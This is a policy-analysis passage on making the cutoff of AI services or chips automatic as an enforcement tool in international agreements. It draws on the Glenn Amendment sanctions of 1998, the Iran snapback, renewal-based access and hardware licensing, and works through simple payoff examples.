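Fines and deposits change what the provider gains by revoking, but the provider still decides whether to revoke. Some laws and treaties try to remove that choice. A law can order the cutoff in advance, a treaty can make it automatic unless somebody votes to stop it, and access can expire on a fixed date. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working without a new licence.

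A provider will get around an automatic cutoff if doing so hurts it less than the cutoff would, just as a government may overrule its own agency. Every automatic rule also leaves some decision to a person, and the rule's strength depends on what that person would lose by enforcing it.

### Laws that order a cutoff

In the 1970s the US Congress began to write penalties for nuclear proliferation into law, so that presidents could not simply overlook it. One was the Glenn Amendment of 1977, which Congress rewrote in 1994 as section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* sets out the amendment's terms. If the president determines that a country with no bomb before 1967 has exploded a nuclear device, he must "forthwith" end most aid, arms sales and government credit to it. He must also stop American banks from lending to its government,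 restrict some exports and oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The law exempts humanitarian aid and food.

The law let the president delay the sanctions by at most 30 days of a congressional session, and he could not waive them on his own. It also contained no procedure for lifting them, which made the penalty harder to drop but gave an offending country nothing to gain by changing course.

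The word "determines" still left the president some discretion. That mattered little for a nuclear test, which no president could overlook. A training run is easier to ignore, so an equivalent law for AI would depend much more on who makes the determination.

#### Whether the laws deterred anyone

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that US nonproliferation sanctions laws worked mostly through deterrence. A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions never starts a weapons programme, so it never appears on a list of sanctioned countries. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions do not stop them.

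The running example shows how counting cutoffs can understate a threat's effect. Suppose ten states could each gain 5 by defecting, and all are certain that they would be cut off if they did. Eight value the service at 10 and two value it at 4, so only the two defect. The provider cuts them off, and neither gives way. A count of cutoffs would show no success in two attempts, although the threat had restrained eight of the ten states.

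Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If he was right, dependence on the United States should have made states less likely to seek the bomb once the laws were in place, and the statistics support this. Miller reports that nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the following three decades. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the argument. They had started their programmes before the laws made sanctions likely, so the threat came as a surprise and could still change their minds.

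Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, discuss a later book in which Miller extended this work. He found that sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases in which a programme was already under way, the low rate his argument predicts. The reviewers find his case convincing but disagree about how much credit the laws deserve. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only a few years before Miller's dividing line of 1976. Miller found a similar pattern after allowing for which states had joined the treaty, but its mere existence may have changed how every state behaved. Julia Macdonald adds that the main suppliers of nuclear equipment began to restrict their sales in the same years.

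Miller concluded that offering benefits works less well than threatening sanctions. Andrew Coe replies that the offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected the benefits whether or not they stopped. He argues that an offer can work as well as a sanction if the recipient believes the benefits depend on restraint.

A law that makes punishment certain does not assure states that they will be rewarded for complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller himself warned that the United States had weakened its threats by punishing states that had complied. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programmes, and in 2018 the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to it. Congress could guard against this in an AI agreement by requiring the provider to keep serving any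 state that inspectors have cleared, as well as to cut off any state they have not.

### The tests of May 1998

India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton made the formal finding against each country within two days of its first tests, without using the 30-day delay. No president had applied section 102(b) before. The automatic part of the law worked, and the United States imposed broad sanctions on two large countries in less than three weeks.

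The law soon affected American farmers. It exempted food aid and private loans for buying food, but not the government credit guarantees that supported wheat sales to Pakistan. Rediff reports that Pakistan proposed to buy up to $250 million of American wheat on credit that fiscal year, and that 37 per cent of the wheat grown in the Pacific Northwest had gone to Pakistan the year before. Pakistan was about to buy another 365,000 tonnes, and sellers had until 15 July to bid.

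On 9 July the Senate passed an exemption for farm credits 98 to 0, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 488* (1998). The House approved it by voice vote on 14 July, and Clinton signed it that night, 45 days after he imposed the sanctions on Pakistan. In a speech printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998), he said American farmers were able to sell Pakistan 300,000 tons of wheat the next day.

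Senator Mitch McConnell, who introduced the bill, argued that "there is no leverage in curtailing or cutting off our sales", only lost income for farmers (Roll Call, *Senate Floor*, 1998). The argument had merit because Pakistan could buy wheat from other countries, so a ban would have cost American farmers a great deal and Pakistan little. Clinton (1998) also said in *Statement on Signing the Agriculture Export Relief Act of 1998* that American farm products should not be "unintended victims" of the law.

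But Congress could have written the farm exemption in 1994 without losing credibility. By rushing it through after India and Pakistan's tests, Congress showed other governments that it would rewrite a penalty that hurt an organised group of voters. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Exempt Agriculture From Sanctions on India, Pakistan* reports that House members worried the harm to farmers outweighed the need to punish the tests. After a cutoff, AI companies could make the same argument about their own losses, and they would have more money than farmers to spend on lobbying.

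#### How the rest of the sanctions ended

The exemption was narrow at first. The U.S. Congress' *Agriculture Export Relief Act of 1998* (1998) covered farm credits only until 30 September 1999, though it exempted medicines permanently. Then the exceptions grew:

- In October 1998 Congress let the president waive many of the economic sanctions for a year. He used this power in December, after India and Pakistan had made commitments about further testing.
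- In October 1999 Congress let him waive all of them without a time limit.
- On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions that remained. Other laws still restricted aid to Pakistan.

Officials had also interpreted the law flexibly. It required the United States to oppose international loans to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration said in July 1998 that it would abstain from an International Monetary Fund vote on one such loan, and it regarded abstaining as compliance.

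The last of the nuclear sanctions ended after three years and four months, and neither country had given up its weapons. A penalty of that length is too short to deter a permanent defection in the running example. Suppose a state gains 5 a year forever by defecting, loses the whole service at once, and later gets it back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cutoff has to last at least seven years for the state to end up worse off than if it had not defected.

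The 1999 law did contain one useful condition: any waiver would lapse if the country tested again. A provider that forgives a defection can copy this by waiving the penalty for that defection but keeping it for a repeat.

### Reversing the vote: the Iran snapback

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 faced a different obstacle. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. If Iran then cheated, an ordinary vote to restore the sanctions would have needed the consent of Russia and China, either of which could veto it. Security Council Resolution 2231 avoided this by reversing the question on which the Council would vote. The procedure, known as snapback, had four steps:

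1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
4. If the Council did not pass it, the old sanctions returned when the 30 days ended.

A veto could now block only a resolution to keep the sanctions off. Russia and China could not protect Iran from the sanctions, because Britain or France could veto any such resolution.

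Reversing a vote in this way can make a large difference. Suppose five governments share control of an AI benefit. Each would vote to cut off a defector with a probability of 70 per cent. Each would also vote to cut off a complying state, out of spite or for leverage, with a probability of 5 per cent. If they vote independently, the results are:

| Voting rule | Defector loses the service | Complying state loses it | Difference |
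|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to revoke | 17% | Almost never | 17 points |
| All five must agree to continue | 99.8% | 23% | 77 points |
| A majority decides | 84% | 0.1% | 84 points |

Deterrence requires a difference of at least 50 points, so only the second and third rules deter. The second rule also causes many wrongful cutoffs. A majority vote does best, but great powers seldom agree to let others outvote them. Real votes are also not independent, because a defector's friends tend to vote together.

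#### What happened when states used it

The United States was the first to try the procedure, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, most because they thought a state that had left could no longer use it, and the Council took no action. The procedure was automatic only after a valid complaint, and it gave nobody the authority to decide whether a complaint was valid.

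France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

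Once the three governments had complained, the procedure worked as intended. But Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67. For six years the Europeans preferred to keep negotiating while they could still use the threat later. They complained in 2025 because their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October. Such a deadline can push a hesitant provider to act, but a provider that lets it pass loses the threat altogether.

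Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had legally returned. UN sanctions work only if governments enforce them, so a state with powerful friends can lose the vote and keep part of its trade. It is hard to tell how much the threat influenced Iran, because Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites in June. An AI provider that runs the service on its own computers can switch it off without any government's help, but the cutoff works only if other suppliers don't step in.

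### Access that runs out

Snapback still needed a government willing to complain. If access ends on a fixed date unless the provider renews it, nobody has to accuse anyone. This sounds like a much stronger threat, but the provider's payoffs after a defection are the same as before:

| Provider's payoff after a defection | If it does nothing | If it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Service continues until revoked | 4 | 0, by revoking |
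| Service ends unless renewed | 0 | 4, by renewing |

A provider that wouldn't revoke access under the first rule will renew it under the second, since it earns 4 either way. A recipient that understands this will defect under both rules.

Expiry still has some effect, because an official has to sign each renewal and may hesitate to do so for a state that everyone suspects. But a determined government will sign anyway, as the United States did in the 1980s with the yearly certificates that kept its aid flowing to Pakistan.

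The rule becomes much stronger if the provider cannot renew until an independent body confirms that the state is complying. A state that defects then gets no confirmation, so its payoff falls from 15 to 5 however much the provider wants the fees. If the state complies, the provider renews and gets 10. The provider no longer has to be willing to lose money, because the decision is made by inspectors who lose nothing by withholding approval.

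Pressure will shift to the inspectors. Without a confirmation, the defector loses 10 a year and the provider loses 4, so together they would pay up to 14 a year for a false confirmation. The inspection body therefore needs the same protection as any agency to which a provider delegates the decision, including a budget that neither the provider nor the defector controls.

Requiring confirmation also gives states a reason not to obstruct inspectors. A state that locks doors and loses records can keep its access if somebody has to prove a defection, but not if access is suspended until somebody confirms restraint. This rule hurts honest states that cannot prove their innocence, for instance because the inspectors want to see a military site. The agreement has to specify what evidence is enough, or the inspectors will have as much discretion as the provider had.

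#### How long each period should last

A state that defects just after a yearly renewal can keep the service for almost twelve months, which may be long enough to finish a training run. Monthly renewal would leave it only a few weeks. But if inspectors wrongly refuse a complying state at 1 per cent of renewals, its yearly chance of an interruption is 1 per cent under yearly renewal and 11 per cent under monthly renewal. The monthly interruptions are shorter, so the state loses the same amount of service on average. A hospital might prefer either one long interruption a century or a short one every nine years, depending on how quickly it can switch to paper.

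A short grace period would help with both problems. The provider could withhold everything except essential services at once, and keep those running for a few weeks so that the inspectors have time to correct any mistake.

The recipient's promise should not expire on the same date as its access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers agreements that end after a fixed time unless the signatories vote to extend them. Such a rule is easy to verify and has good precedents. But developers that expect the limits to end could spend the last months preparing to race, and the end date would give opponents of the limits an occasion to lobby. If access must be renewed every month but the promise lasts ten years, a missed renewal puts pressure on the recipient without freeing it from its promise.

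### Chips that need permission to run

Chips in the recipient's own data centres are harder to withdraw than API access, so several proposals would build an expiry date into the hardware. The chip would periodically check for a valid digital licence and stop or slow down if it found none. Whoever issues the licences could then end the benefit without physical access to the chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would carry a second, secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or enforce limits on what it could do next. If the limits worked, the chip could not be used in a forbidden training run, so there would be no defection on those chips to punish.

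People still have to choose the limits and change them as technology changes, so they regain discretion at the first update. The design could give each set of rules a limited lifetime and keep a permanent basic set as a fallback. A disagreement over the new rules would then leave the recipient with reduced service instead of none.

Another proposal would require each signatory state's data centres to get regular approval from the other signatories, each of which would hold a key and could halt the work by withholding it. This suits rivals such as the United States and China better than a provider and a small recipient, because the recipient would have no comparable leverage over the provider.

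#### How ready the technology is

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research. But it also concluded that engineers could probably design and test one form of hardware guarantee in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, yet Finke, writing in 2026, still treats hardware that could halt another signatory's AI development as something to hope for. Finke therefore plans for an agreement without it, and expects the great powers to comply with that agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

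One difficulty is that rivals must trust the same device, and each might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. Testing one chip in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

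A bargain signed at the end of 2026 would therefore have to rely on the means that already work: cloud accounts, API access and deliveries of new chips. Older chips would still be a problem after the new ones arrived, because a state could gather enough of them to train a model outside the system.

#### Being able to revoke and being willing to

A provider that has a switch to cut off access may still not want to use it. If the provider in the running example issues the chip licences and earns 4 a year from them, it will issue one to a defector too.

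However, the switch can indirectly make the provider more willing to revoke access, depending on when the state pays. Suppose the state paid for its chips when it bought them, and the provider now earns only 0.5 a year for renewing their licences. If no further sales are at stake, switching the chips off costs the provider 0.5 instead of 4. The provider would then switch them off to deter the next state even if its own discount factor were as low as 0.08, compared with 0.4 in the original example. A switch therefore makes chips the state already owns an almost ideal benefit to threaten to revoke, because the state depends on them and has already paid the provider for them.

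For the same reason, the provider would lose little by switching off the chips of a state that has kept its promise. It could use that threat to demand a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations, and risk only 0.5 a year plus whatever it would lose from scaring off other buyers. An independent licensing body therefore matters more for chips than for services that customers pay for monthly.

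Keys that rivals hold to each other's data centres have the opposite weakness. If one state withholds its key to punish a defection, the other will probably do the same, and both will lose computing. Each side may therefore tolerate small violations, just as nuclear powers do not go to war over every breach of an arms treaty.

### Mistakes, misuse and refusal

An automatic cutoff prevents the provider from backing down, but also from excusing an accidental violation. A chip that loses contact with its licence server stops working whatever the reason. A software fault or a stolen signing key could therefore shut down every data centre in a country at once, including the ones that run its hospitals. The more reliably a system cuts off defectors without human judgement, the more it needs a quick way to correct errors, and whoever controls that correction has the discretion that the automatic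 rule was meant to remove.

Requiring several states to agree to a shutdown lowers the risk of abuse. Suppose ten states each hold a key, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of withholding it without good reason. If any one of them can stop the recipient's computers, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is nearly 10 per cent a year. If three must agree, and they decide independently, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. But three states must then also agree to punish a real defector, and the more states that must agree, the closer the system comes to the consensus vote that snapback was meant to avoid.

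Recipients may refuse the arrangement even if it works well. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips or switch them off from abroad. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. European governments had similar worries about American AI services after the shutdown of June 2026. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* itself warns that one bloc might use flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

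The risk of a wrongful cutoff that a recipient will accept depends on its alternatives. Suppose a recipient intends to keep its promise and can choose between a service worth 10 with a cutoff switch and one worth 8 without. It will accept the switch only if it thinks the chance of a wrongful cutoff is below 20 per cent. If the second service improves to 9.5, that limit falls to 5 per cent. Because a supplier can win customers by leaving out the switch, suppliers would have to adopt it together, and each would be tempted to leave it out.
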